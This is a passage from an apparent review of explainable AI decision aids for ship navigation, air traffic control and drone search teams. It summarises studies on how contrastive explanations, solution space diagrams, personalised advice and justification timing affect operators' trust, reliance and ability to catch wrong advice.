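Still, the idea fits trial 3, where the officers wanted to break a rule that the planner had followed and the students were reluctant to break one when the aid advised it. Both groups would want to know how the system had weighed the rule, which an explanation that gives only the passing distance would leave out. Giving instructions beforehand is also practical because nobody has to read them during an encounter.

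The students were not good at spotting the aid's mistakes, even though they knew what it had considered. They followed 68% of its wrong advice, close to the 72% for correct turn advice. The rate for wrong advice in the earlier study was higher, at 85%.

In the second experiment, the researchers made the aid less reliable. Of its 40 recommendations, 32 were to turn, and 24 of those were correct. If its reliability had stayed the same, 28 of the 40 would have been correct turns. About half of the 56 students also saw the aid's confidence level for each recommendation.

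| | With confidence scores | Without confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct turn advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Followed wrong turn advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the larger one was in the wrong direction. Overall, students responded appropriately to about 67% of the turn advice with the scores and 68% without them. The scores may have varied too little to help. The aid was right every time on the easiest problems and only 59% of the time on the hardest, but its confidence scores ranged only from 65% to 80%.

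Experienced mariners have similar concerns about bad advice. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 people with nautical training, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. The respondents judged a series of traffic pictures themselves, then saw them again with an assistant's decision and scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. These scores do not answer a contrastive question, because a navigator can know that the rudder mattered more than speed without knowing why the ship should turn to starboard rather than to port.

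Respondents tended to disagree that the assistant had changed what they intended to do, with a median answer of 2 out of 5. They had little reason to change their minds, because the assistant was always right and they had mostly reached the expected decisions themselves, so this result doesn't show that explanations fail to persuade navigators. Their trust was almost the same in a simple encounter and in crowded waters.

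In written comments, respondents worried that junior officers would stop learning to judge traffic for themselves, and that faulty sensors or GPS interference would lead to wrong advice. A contrastive explanation would not remove the risk from bad data, because the distances in it come from the same data. The display built by Jose and colleagues listed what the system had perceived about each vessel, so a navigator could check it, but it lacked the electronic chart, radar plotting and live camera view that a navigator would normally use for that check.

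## Air traffic: advice to controllers and pilots

An air traffic controller watches many aircraft at once and must keep each pair at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. A conflict is a prediction that two of them will come closer than that. Decision-support systems can propose a new heading or speed for one of the aircraft, and the controller accepts, changes or rejects the advice before instructing the pilot.

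Controllers, like the navigators in the ship study, often have their own solution in mind, and it becomes the foil. Without that solution as input, a system cannot compare it with the advice. One remedy is to show every safe option at once, so that controllers can look for their own.

### How a solution space diagram works

The solution space diagram does this for headings and speeds. *Ecological interface design* (Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues, 2017) explains its geometry, which a made-up conflict can illustrate. Aircraft A flies north at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles a minute. Aircraft B is 20 miles further north and 20 miles to the east, flying west at the same speed. Both will reach the same point in two and a half minutes.

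1. Subtract B's velocity from A's. This gives A's motion as seen from B, which in this case points straight at B.
2. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 miles around B, and two lines from A that just touch it. B is 28.3 miles away, so each line makes an angle of arcsin(5 ÷ 28.3), or about 10 degrees, with the direct line to B. Any relative motion between the two lines leads to a conflict.
3. Add B's velocity back. The wedge between the lines now covers all the velocities of A that would lead to a conflict with B.
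4. Keep only the speeds that A can fly, which form a ring around A on the radar screen. Repeat the process for every other aircraft nearby.

Each point in the ring stands for one choice of heading and speed. Its direction from the centre gives the heading, and its distance from the centre gives the speed. Choices inside the red wedges, called velocity obstacles, are unsafe, and all others are safe. Roboticists invented velocity obstacles and aviation researchers later adopted them, according to *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025).

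In the example, A can avoid B by turning a little more than 20 degrees to either side. Slowing down would work only below about 334 knots, so if A's speed range is 420 to 500 knots, the diagram shows no safe speed on the present heading. If a third aircraft's wedge covered the left turns, a controller could see why A should not turn left and how far right it would have to turn. Krarup and colleagues' program would have needed a separate question and a new plan for each alternative.

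The diagram shows which choices are safe but not why the system prefers one of them. Turns of 25 and 60 degrees may both lie outside the red, and the controller has to judge which is better for the flight. The diagram also covers only a single change of course or speed. In *Solution space path planning*, Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) describe a related display that marks where a controller could safely place one extra waypoint, and they extend the idea to a planner that finds routes with several turns. The planner's fastest version needs an average of 3.2 milliseconds per route in a Dutch sector, which is fast enough for a controller to try alternatives without waiting. They have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better.

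The Maastricht control centre, which handles up to 5,500 flights a day, introduced a tool of this kind, called LORD, in March 2024. According to TU Delft, whose research led to the tool, the centre's earlier software pointed out possible conflicts but left controllers to work out the solutions.

### A safe gap that isn't there

The diagram's accuracy depends on its position data. In the version Borst and colleagues tested, the radar screen showed positions measured by radar, while the wedges were based on positions the aircraft broadcast. Field studies have found discrepancies of up to 7.5 nautical miles between the two. If an aircraft reports a position behind its real one, its wedge shifts, and the diagram may show a safe gap where there is none.

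A controller can notice this because a wedge should point roughly towards the aircraft that causes it. In heavy traffic, the wedges overlap and are hard to match to aircraft. Beyond about 50 miles, the mismatch is too small to see.

Sixteen students and staff at Delft, none a professional controller, tried to catch such errors while supervising an automated system. Half of the participants could click on a wedge to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its wedge. The highlighting helped them detect and diagnose faults significantly better in complex traffic. However, they did not reject significantly more wrong recommendations than the other group, and both groups often accepted wrong ones.

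An aircraft became available for manual control only after the system had given advice about it. Many participants accepted the advice as a quick way to get control, then steered the aircraft themselves. Acceptance therefore did not always mean that they believed the advice, and counts of correct acceptance and rejection can be misleading if people have another reason for their choice.

### Six displays from two projects

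ARTIMATION and MAHALO, two projects in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, each tested three displays of conflict advice.

| Project | Display | What the controller sees |
|---|---|---|
| ARTIMATION | Bare solution | The new trajectories, the instructions to give in order, and the smallest distance between the aircraft |
| ARTIMATION | Heat map | The solution, with green areas where the program found safe trajectories and red areas where it found conflicts |
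| ARTIMATION | Storyboard | A step-by-step preview, a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller does not act at once |
| MAHALO | Vector | A line showing the advised heading |
| MAHALO | Vector and diagram | The line, with a solution space diagram |
| MAHALO | Vector, diagram and text | Both of these, with a sentence that gives the separation the advice aims for |

The heat map looks similar to a solution space diagram, but it is built from the trajectories that ARTIMATION's genetic algorithm tried during its search. The algorithm starts with many candidate sets of trajectories, scores them, keeps mostly the best, and then varies and recombines them. The scores depend on how long any conflicts last, how long the routes are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. The heat map blurs the trajectories tried into coloured areas, so an area without colour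 may be one that the algorithm never tried. The solution space diagram is calculated from the geometry of the traffic and covers every heading and speed.

The storyboard is the closest of the six to a contrastive explanation because it shows another solution alongside the advice. As in the ship study, the system chooses this foil, so it may not be the alternative the controller had in mind.

### Why controllers preferred the bare solution

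*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues) reports ARTIMATION's test with 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one of the displays for up to a minute and drew the solution they would use.

All 11 experts and six students preferred the bare solution, while three students preferred the heat map and one the storyboard. Experts said the bare solution was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Experts and students together found it significantly more acceptable than either of the other displays. Trust did not differ significantly between the three.

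The ratings for two questions about understanding suggest what went wrong with the richer displays. The scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Conflict | Bare solution | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Easy | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| "The solution was easy to understand" | Hard | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Easy | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
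| "I understand why the proposed solution has been generated" | Hard | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The explanations made the solution harder to read, and people did not feel they understood the reasons any better. The figures are all multiples of one-ninth, so they probably come from only nine of the 21 people.

Controllers gave time pressure as a reason for their preference, but the experiment put them under little of it. Everyone had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, with only one conflict to solve and no other traffic to manage. Their comments are predictions about their normal work, where time spent on one conflict takes attention from the rest of the sector. They also knew displays like the bare solution already and had little practice with the others. Experts may have reacted better to the storyboard, based on a measure of brain activity that the researchers associate with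 acceptance, but the difference was not significant.

Hurter and colleagues recommend leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide very quickly, and using them in training and in reviews after the event. This is sensible advice about workload, but the study provides less evidence about safety because it did not test whether any of the displays helped people catch a bad solution. Some participants feared that controllers who came to trust such a tool would carry out its suggestions without checking them.

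Experts tended to compare the advice with their own solution and assume that theirs was better. One said he would hesitate to accept somebody else's solution because he might not be able to recover quickly if it went wrong. Students were more open to the advice but doubted themselves when it differed from their plan. For both groups, the important comparison was between the advice and their own solution, which none of the displays showed.

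### Advice that matches the controller

MAHALO tried to reduce the disagreement itself. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues first had 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden each solve 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they had the same controllers supervise an automated system that handled the routine traffic and gave advice on two of those conflicts, each repeated nine times. The advice followed the controller's own habits, the group's habits, or the best solution according to a program, and each kind of advice was shown with each of the three displays. The researchers analysed the results of 32 controllers.

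The choice of display had no significant overall effect on any measure. The kind of advice significantly affected how much controllers agreed with it and how much they changed it, but personal advice was not always the most welcome. The table shows the average change, in nautical miles, that controllers made to the advised separation in one of the conflicts.

| Site | Personal advice | Group advice | Optimal advice |
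|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

The Italian controllers also agreed significantly more with the optimal advice than with the personal advice. This is less surprising given that the personal advice was only loosely tailored to each controller. Each controller had solved each type of conflict only six times, and most of them varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each person, so they based the personal advice on whatever patterns they could find.

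The "optimal" advice for this conflict also differed between the countries, with a target separation of 6.6 miles in Italy and 10.7 in Sweden. In the example with aircraft A and B, a separation of 6.6 miles would take a turn of about 27 degrees, and 10.7 miles would take about 44. Both turns are safe, but a controller who normally leaves 7 miles would see the larger one as a needless detour.

Westin and colleagues therefore compared controllers whose usual margin was close to that of the optimal advice with those whose margin was further away. In the other Italian conflict, with the fullest display, the closer group typically left the separation unchanged, while the further group changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The further group also tended to respond less favourably as the display gave more information, probably because a sentence stating the intended margin makes it easy for controllers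 to notice that they would choose a different one.

An explanation that lowers acceptance in this way has succeeded. Westin and colleagues similarly argue that transparency should help controllers judge whether advice suits the situation, whether or not they then agree with it.

The conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable fits the Swedish results better than the Italian ones. An earlier project, MUFASA, provides clearer evidence. In it, 16 controllers saw disguised replays of their own past solutions, presented as the system's advice. The controllers accepted these more often than other advice and responded faster. But advice that copies a controller's habits will also copy the bad ones, and a controller is unlikely to spot a mistake that looks like their own work.

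Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) draw on both projects in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*. They suggest that more personalised systems may need less transparency, and that in urgent situations stating the separation the advice aims for would be enough. They also report that MAHALO's controllers used the solution space diagram to work out their own solutions or adjust the system's. Ratings of the advice would not measure this benefit.

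The guidelines add that an effective system does not necessarily need to be transparent. Controllers would still need a way to tell when it had stopped being effective.

### Drone traffic, in normal operation and after a failure

Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, asked what people would want to know in both situations. They studied a planned system that would route drones around passenger aircraft near Rotterdam airport, with a human supervisor. They distinguish three kinds of transparency:

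- Operational transparency covers the proposed route, its purpose and its expected results, such as how close the drone will come to other aircraft.
- Domain transparency covers the limits on any possible route, including safe distances, battery range, wind and the area where the drone may fly.
- Engineering transparency covers how the program found the route: the alternatives it explored, their costs and the order of the search.

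Zou and Borst turned these into 20 pieces of information, and 12 controllers and 12 drone experts rated how useful each would be. In one scenario, a drone carrying medical supplies between two hospitals had to cross the path of a landing aircraft. In another, the program failed to find a route for the drone. A third involved several drones with different missions.

Both groups rated operational information significantly more useful than engineering information. One controller wanted to know why the system had chosen a route and what the route's disadvantages were, but not how the system had found it. The explanations in the ship study would not have satisfied this controller, because they left out everything that favoured the alternative.

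Participants were less interested in the counterfactual explanation that used the old route as the foil, showing what would happen if the drone kept to it. Zou and Borst think this is because drones change their routes so often that the previous one soon loses its meaning. They suggest comparing the new route with the direct line to the destination, which would show why the drone cannot fly straight there and when it will be able to.

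Drone experts liked to see the probability that two aircraft would come too close, but controllers cared more about where this would happen and how small the distance would be. One controller said that controllers do not work with probabilities. Wind data got low ratings too. Zou and Borst propose showing the areas that the wind makes unsafe for a particular drone, so that the supervisor would not have to work them out.

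When the program failed to find a route, people had no route to judge, so they wanted to know more about its inner workings to understand why it had failed. Zou and Borst describe how a supervisor might investigate. The predicted conflict on the old route shows why the drone needed a new one. The limits may then show that the battery is too low for a detour. If neither explains the failure, the cause may be the search itself. For example, the program's grid may have been too coarse to include a narrow but safe gap. The supervisor could fly the drone through that gap, but rerouting won't help if the battery is too low.

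The evidence for this shift is limited. Controllers rated engineering information significantly higher after a failure than in the scenario with several drones, but not significantly higher than in the simple scenario. The drone experts' ratings did not differ significantly between scenarios. All the participants answered a questionnaire about a system they had never used. Their answers suggest that people want the most information after a failure, when they may have the least time to read it. Zou and Borst recommend training supervisors to find the relevant information quickly.

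### When the person supplies the counterfactual

Personalised advice requires a model of what a particular person would choose, and MAHALO showed that such a model is hard to build from a few examples. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from each example by asking people what would change their minds.

The study used the Cognitive Shadow, a program that learns how someone makes decisions and alerts them when a new decision doesn't fit the pattern. Participants chose whether an aircraft facing bad weather should stay on course, fly around the weather on one of two sides, or climb over it. They had to weigh fuel against distance from the storm, but could decide how much each mattered. The 44 participants were students and employees of a Canadian university, not pilots.

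Each participant first chose the best option in 130 cases. In 20 further cases, they also named their second choice and changed one factor until they preferred it to the first. For half of the participants, the program learned from all 130 ordinary choices. For the other half, it learned from the first 110 ordinary choices and the 20 altered cases. The program then predicted each participant's choices in 20 new cases.

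| Trained on | Agreement with the first answer | Agreement after seeing the program's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary choices only | 71.8% | 85.9% |
| Ordinary choices and altered cases | 58.9% | 72.3% |

The altered cases seem to have made the predictions worse, but part of the gap may be due to differences between the two groups of people. When the researchers trained both kinds of model on every participant's data, the altered cases still did not help on average, but the difference was not significant (67.5% without them and 63.6% with them).

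An example shows why the size of the change matters. Suppose someone prefers a detour that uses 200 kg of fuel and passes 20 miles from the storm to one that uses 300 kg and passes 30 miles away. They would switch if the second detour used 260 kg or less. If they lower its fuel use to 250 kg, the program learns that the switch happens between 250 and 300 kg. If they lower it to 100 kg, the program learns only that it happens between 100 and 300 kg. The second detour is then better on both fuel and distance, so almost anyone would choose it, and the choice reveals very little about this person.

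Most participants made large changes to the cases. The program therefore learned from 20 artificial cases that gave little information about where the person's preferences changed, instead of 20 ordinary choices that resembled the cases it would have to predict. Where the changes were smaller, the altered cases tended to improve the predictions (the correlation between the size of the change and the improvement was −0.34), and people rejected the program's advice less often.

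The researchers measured the distance between the option a person had first chosen and the altered second option, not the size of the change. In the example, lowering the fuel use to 200 kg is a larger change than lowering it to 250 kg and gives the program less information, but it would count as a smaller distance because it makes the two detours equal on fuel. The correlation therefore only indirectly supports the idea that small changes work better.

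The method also worked better for people who, in the altered cases, less often preferred an option that another one beat on every factor (r = 0.42). Such a preference makes no sense as a trade-off between fuel and safety, so it can only make that trade-off harder for a program to learn.

Among people whose program had learned from ordinary choices (the table's second column), the first answer differed from the prediction in about 28% of cases, and people switched to the predicted answer in half of these. Some may have been correcting a slip, which is what the Cognitive Shadow is for, but others may have abandoned a choice they had good reasons for because the program's model of them was wrong. The study had no independent standard for a right answer, so its results don't show how often each happened.

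Ramon Alaman and colleagues now plan to have the program propose the changes and the person confirm them. The program could ask, "Would you take the second detour if it used 270 kg?" and adjust the figure after each answer. A no at 270 kg and a yes at 255 kg would put the switching point between those two figures, and the person would not have to invent any cases.

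## Search teams: drones that advise a person where to go

Drones can quickly search an area for missing people or buried explosives, but a person usually has to do the digging, defusing or rescuing. The drones can advise that person where to go next. Their advice changes as they fly, because every sensor reading alters the estimate of where the targets are. A searcher heading to one place may suddenly receive directions to another and wonder why.

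Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a program that decides when a change in the recommended path needs a reason and what the reason should contain. They call the reason a justification because it is meant to convince or influence the searcher. They tested the program in a computer game in which a player digs for treasure in a maze while simulated drones with unreliable detectors fly overhead. The fact is always the path the drones newly recommend, and the foil is the one they recommended before.

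### How one reading changes the advice

The drones keep a map of the probability that each square contains a target. It resembles the risk map of a supply drone, except that the searcher favors squares with high numbers. After each reading, the program updates the map with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

*Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams* (Luebbers, 2024) gives figures from an earlier experiment that can illustrate the update. People searched a grid of 45 squares for four virtual mines with the help of one simulated drone. The drone's detector gave a signal at 99% of squares with a mine, but also at 10% of empty ones.

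Before any readings, each square has a 4 in 45 chance of containing a mine, or about 9%. In 450 such squares there would be 40 mines, and the detector would signal at nearly all of them and at 41 of the 410 empty squares. A signal is therefore about as likely to be a false alarm as a mine. This table treats every square and reading as independent.

| Readings over a square | Chance of a mine |
|---|---|
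| None | 9% |
| One signal | 49% |
| Two signals | 91% |
| A signal, then no signal | 1% |

If a searcher is walking towards a square with a single signal and the drone passes over that square again and detects nothing, the chance drops from 49% to 1% and the arrow on the searcher's display turns round. This is likely to happen often, because the planner in that experiment sent the drone to squares with a chance near 50%, such as this one, where another reading is most informative.

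Luebbers, Tabrez and Hayes report in *Augmented Reality-Based Explainable AI Strategies for Establishing Appropriate Reliance and Trust* that participants found these "switchbacks" confusing and took them as a sign that the system was unsure. One complained that with arrows alone "you couldn't see why the system was changing its mind". The paper suggests adding a small penalty for changing the path, so that the planner does so only for a worthwhile gain, and having the planner justify the changes it still makes.

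### When to interrupt

Reading a reason takes attention, and people stop responding to explanations that appear too often. The program therefore gives a reason only when its estimated value, V, exceeds the penalty for interrupting, C. V depends on two differences between the program's recommendation and what the searcher expects.

D is the gap in expected reward:

D = | reward the program predicts for its path − reward the searcher expects from their own path |

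T measures the difference between the two paths. The program adds up λᵈ for every square that lies on only one of them, where d is the square's distance from the searcher and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is ½ and six squares lie on only one path. If two of them are 1 square away, two are 2 away and two are 3 away, T is 1.75. If the three pairs are instead 4, 5 and 6 squares away, T is only about 0.22. The formula gives nearby squares more weight because people care more about changes close to them.

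The value is then

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT)

and the program gives a reason if V − C > 0. A large gap of either kind can trigger a reason, and so can two moderate ones. The designers set α, β, γ, κ and C by hand for each task.

D can be very different from the loss from ignoring the new advice. In this example, each mine found counts as a reward of 1. The searcher thinks the old square has a 49% chance of holding a mine, but that chance has just dropped to 1%, and the new path leads to another square with a 49% chance. D is then 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so only T can trigger a reason, even though a searcher who ignores the advice will almost certainly find nothing. If a second signal instead raises the old square's chance from 49% to 91%, D is 0.42, which may be enough to trigger a reason although the searcher is already going to the right place.

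In decision theory, the value of information is usually how much it improves a decision. By that standard, a reason that persuaded the searcher would be worth 0.48 in the first case and nothing in the second. The rule instead measures surprise, which is still a sensible thing to respond to, since Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, found that users of a kitchen-cleaning robot wanted explanations when its behaviour surprised them. But a searcher with little time might prefer a rule that also took into account how much worse the wrong choice would be.

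### Can the program tell what a searcher expects?

Both gaps depend on the path the searcher has in mind, which the program cannot observe. The program assumes that the searcher expects to follow its last recommended path and is relying on the map behind that recommendation. Luebbers describes this as treating the person as a rational agent who lacks only information about the rewards.

The assumption is reasonable in the treasure hunt, where players learn about the treasure mainly from the drones. But players who received no justifications departed from the advice on about 30% of their moves, so they often seem to have had their own plans. The rule can then fail to justify unchanged advice that a player disagrees with, because both gaps are zero. It can also make the program interrupt a player to justify a new path that the player already wanted.

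Real searchers know many other things that the program does not. In *Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments*, Ray, Pandey and Ahmed (2026) tested how well a system could learn the priorities of ten public safety experts. Their scenario was a search for an overdue backpacker in the Colorado mountains after unexpected snow and high winds. A rescuer might reason that the backpacker had taken shelter from the west wind, or that a car parked at an unusual access point made the stated destination less likely.

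The experts described their priorities by sketching areas on a map, marking places to visit or avoid, and choosing important features such as trails. They then compared 12 pairs of possible flight paths. The system's choices, based on those priorities, matched theirs only 57% of the time on average. Several experts cared about peaks and ridges, which the system could not represent. The comparison with the treasure hunt is indirect, because Ray and colleagues estimated what people valued, not which path they expected to take. Still, a program that relies only on its own last recommendation should do worse with an experienced rescuer than with a treasure-hunt player.

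Searchers who can ask for a reason do not have to depend on the program's guess. In *Analysing Explanation-Related Interactions in Collaborative Perception-Cognition-Communication-Action*, Roig Vilamala, Furby and colleagues (2024) studied the messages people sent each other during a simulated emergency. Most of the explanation-related messages asked for clarification of a decision or action. Searchers also need to be able to correct the map, which the treasure hunt did not allow. Luebbers proposes letting them sketch on the map to raise or lower a region's probability.

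### Four ways to justify a new path

A policy-based justification compares the results of following each path, while an environment-based justification shows the facts about the area that led to the change. Luebbers and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends a site for a wind turbine. A policy-based justification could include the power a turbine would produce at each site, and an environment-based one could include the wind speeds there.

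Either kind can be local, covering only the next target, or global, covering the whole task. The figures in these examples are made up.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-based | "The new path takes about 6 moves to reach a treasure. The old path takes about 11." | "You will find about 9 treasures in all on the new path and 7 on the old one." |
| Environment-based | The map shows the chance of treasure at the two destinations before and after the update: 49% then 1% at the old one, 9% then 49% at the new one. | The map shows the same percentages, with colours for the chance of treasure everywhere in the maze. |

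Luebbers and colleagues call all four types of explanation counterfactual. The policy-based ones are forecasts of what would happen on each path. The environment-based ones come closer to giving reasons, because they show the change in the map that made the planner switch paths. None of the four gives a threshold, such as the minimum probability of treasure at the old destination that would keep the planner on the old path.

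The totals in the global policy-based version are also less reliable than they look, because the program cannot calculate them exactly. It estimates them with a rule of thumb that combines the odds for the recommended path with the uncertainty of the whole map.

### Ten raters and 91 players

To test the timing rule, Luebbers and colleagues showed ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction recordings of three 21-turn games. The program offered a justification on every turn in one game, every fourth turn in another, and according to the rule in the third. The students rated from 1 to 5 how useful a justification would be at each of these points.

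The average rating was 2.34 when justifications came every turn, 2.74 when they came every fourth turn and 4.16 when the rule chose the timing. The rule and the four-turn interval each produced five justifications, so the rule's higher rating comes from better timing, not just from fewer interruptions. But the students were watching someone else's game, so their ratings don't show whether well-timed justifications lead players to better decisions.

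The larger experiment used the rule throughout and varied the content. Its 91 participants, recruited online, each played two rounds of 60 turns in a maze with 25 treasures and earned five cents for each treasure found. Each participant saw one of the four kinds of justification or none, and each group had 17 to 19 people.

| | Global policy | Local policy | Global environment | Local environment | None |
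|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice followed, all turns | 84.7% | 81.5% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Advice followed, turns with a justification | 56.5% | 54.5% | 40.6% | 49.5% | 48.5% |
| Treasures found | 9.3 | 8.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Seconds per move, turns with a justification | 1.7 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 1.9 |

(For the group without justifications, the second and fourth rows cover the turns on which the rule would have triggered one.)

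When results from both versions were combined, players who saw policy-based justifications followed significantly more advice and found significantly more treasure than players who saw environment-based justifications or none. Environment-based justifications did not significantly improve either measure compared with no justifications.

Surprisingly, the policy-based justifications had less effect on the turns when they appeared than over the whole game. Players who saw them followed 13 percentage points more of the advice overall than players who saw none, but on turns with a justification, the difference was only 7 points and was not significant. One possible reason is that players who accepted a new path then stayed on it for several turns. Another is that seeing the justifications made players more willing to follow the drones in general, even on turns without one.

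The players' speed suggests that they did not examine the reasons closely. The local policy-based sentence in the game had 21 words, which would normally take about five seconds to read, but players made their move in less than two seconds. They may have learned to look only at the two numbers.

Players moved more slowly when they were given environment-based justifications, which Luebbers and colleagues interpret as a sign of more deliberate thinking. The display may also explain part of the delay, because it switched between old and new probabilities every 1.5 seconds and players had to wait to see both.

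### Following advice and deciding well

The treasure hunt cannot show which justifications helped players tell good advice from bad, because following the drones' advice was nearly always a good idea. The more advice players followed, the more treasure they found (a correlation of 0.77).

Luebbers notes that the advice was of little use at the start of each round, before the drones had gathered many readings. If a justification helped people judge advice, they should have followed the early advice less often than the later advice. Some of the data could help test this, but the published results give only averages over the whole game.

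Luebbers and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They say policy-based justifications are persuasive because they leave "little room to think critically about or question the accuracy" of the claim, and that players would probably have done much worse with less competent drones. One benefit they see in greater compliance is that it makes people more predictable, which helps the planner coordinate the team. The searcher, however, bears the risk of walking into the wrong place.

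In the mine example, the explanation "The new path takes 6 moves instead of 11" leaves out the fact that the recommendation depends on one signal from a detector with many false alarms. A map that shows the 49% figure hints at this uncertainty, and the searcher could ask the drone for another pass before setting out.

Players followed the drones' advice most often when it came with policy-based justifications, but they trusted those drones least. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average trust rating was 4.05 for drones with policy-based justifications, 5.03 for drones with environment-based ones and 4.87 for drones with none. They also found the environment-based justifications easier to understand and more informative. Designers would therefore choose different justifications depending on whether they looked only at compliance or only at questionnaire answers.

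High ratings do not prove understanding either. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2023), online participants watched videos of robots carrying out an inspection. Adding the robot's history to an explanation helped people keep an accurate picture of its behaviour only if the explanation also included context. Some explanations without enough context left people with misplaced confidence.

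Luebbers and colleagues recommend policy-based justifications when the drones are more competent than the person or when time is very short, and environment-based ones when the person has expertise the drones lack. In their prototype for an augmented-reality headset, the drone's confidence determines which kind appears. The searcher sees a sentence comparing the paths when confidence is high and a map of the probabilities when it is low.

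This works only if the program's confidence is justified. Suppose the mine detector gives false alarms on 30% of empty squares instead of the 10% the program assumes, perhaps because the ground contains scrap metal. After two signals the program still calculates a 91% chance of a mine, but the true figure is about 52%. The headset would then hide the probabilities and show the more persuasive message just when the searcher most needs to question the detector.

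Showing the evidence need not slow people down. In the mine experiment, the 19 participants took an average of 253 seconds with arrows alone, 297 with a coloured probability map alone and 237 with both. They also trusted the combination more than the arrows alone. However, everyone used the combination last, so practice may account for some of its speed.

### Supervising several drones

So far the searcher has judged one recommendation at a time. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studies people who supervise up to four autonomous drones. For example, a drone that detects mist flies lower and slower, and one that detects a person starts to follow them. The supervisor has to notice these decisions and step in if one is wrong.

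The participants were 78 crowd workers with no drone experience and seven people who flew, built or researched drones. They watched videos of simulated missions lasting about 90 seconds and then described what had happened. Each crowd worker saw one of the five videos, while the experts saw all five.

In two of the videos, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. One video gave short explanations, which showed the event and the drone's response next to the drone's position on the map. The other added a box with more detail, including images from the drone's camera. With the short explanations, 64% of the crowd workers noticed both events and understood the responses, compared with 48% with the detailed ones.

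Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced people's awareness of the situation. This is plausible, but with about 16 people per video, the difference amounts to two or three people. Perceived workload was about the same, with median scores of 84.5 for the detailed version and 86 for the short one. The most common complaint across all the videos was that things happened too fast, so the number of simultaneous events may have been a bigger problem than the length of the explanations.

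Short explanations did not help people catch mistakes. In the video with short explanations, only two of the seven experts noticed that the report of mist was false. The display had left out the details because the drone's confidence was high. The headset prototype had the same weakness.

In another video, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to track it. Five of the seven experts accepted that a person was there. The crowd workers answered 23% of the questions about the mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a video in which a drone correctly identified mist. Most of them had looked at the camera footage or wanted to, but many found it hard to make out objects in it, which limited its use as evidence.

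The paper also says that explanations made people more inclined to accept the drones' mistakes. The study cannot establish this, because every video included explanations.

Its practical advice is still sound. A display should give priority to decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission, and keep each explanation to about four pieces of information. When a drone is unsure, the display should encourage the supervisor to check the video instead of just giving a confidence score. Clear requests for action are also valuable. When one drone's return system was failing, the display replaced the drone's status with a blinking message that it needed manual control, and six of the seven experts noticed the failure and said they would take over.

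### When the searcher's path looks better afterwards

A searcher may also want to propose a path and ask why the drone did not take it. Uncertainty makes this question harder to answer than for the warehouse robots. The drone follows a policy, a rule that specifies its next action after each possible observation, so its route depends on what it detects along the way.

*Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg, 2024) compares a POMDP policy with a path the user draws after the search. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a mathematical model of decisions made when the true situation is partly hidden.) The method calculates how well each would do on average over every place the target could have been.

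In the main example, a robot searches a grid of 25 squares for a missing person, who is equally likely to be in any of them. The robot receives unreliable clues when it is within one square of the person. It earns 500 points for finding the person and 3 for visiting a square that the user has marked as interesting, and rewards count for less the later they come.

The person turns out to be in the far corner. The robot gets there by a winding route that misses the marked square. The user draws a direct path to the person through that square and asks why the robot did not take it. The drawn path would have been better for this location, scoring 334 points compared with the robot's 270. The scores fit a loss of 5% of the reward per move, with 12 moves for the robot and eight for the drawn path.

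The averages give a very different result. The first two columns show how often each option earns each reward, with later rewards counted less. Kraske and colleagues call these figures feature expectations. The last column is the sum of these figures, each multiplied by its reward.

| | Marked square (3 points) | Missing person (500 points) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's policy | 0.036 | 0.731 | 366 |
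| User's path | 0.684 | 0.296 | 150 |

The drawn path crosses nine of the 25 squares, so it finds the person 36% of the time, and the discount for delay reduces this to 0.296. An explanation could therefore read: "Your path would have been faster this time, but it would have missed the person in 16 of the 25 possible locations." This would help a team reviewing a search tell a bad decision from bad luck.

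The comparison is unfair to the user in one respect, because the robot's policy responds to clues while the method assumes that the user would stick to the drawn path whatever happened. A rescuer who saw a footprint would turn aside. Kraske and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling how people respond to new information. Without such a model, the method can show that a fixed path is worse than the policy, but not that the rescuer's own judgement would have been worse.

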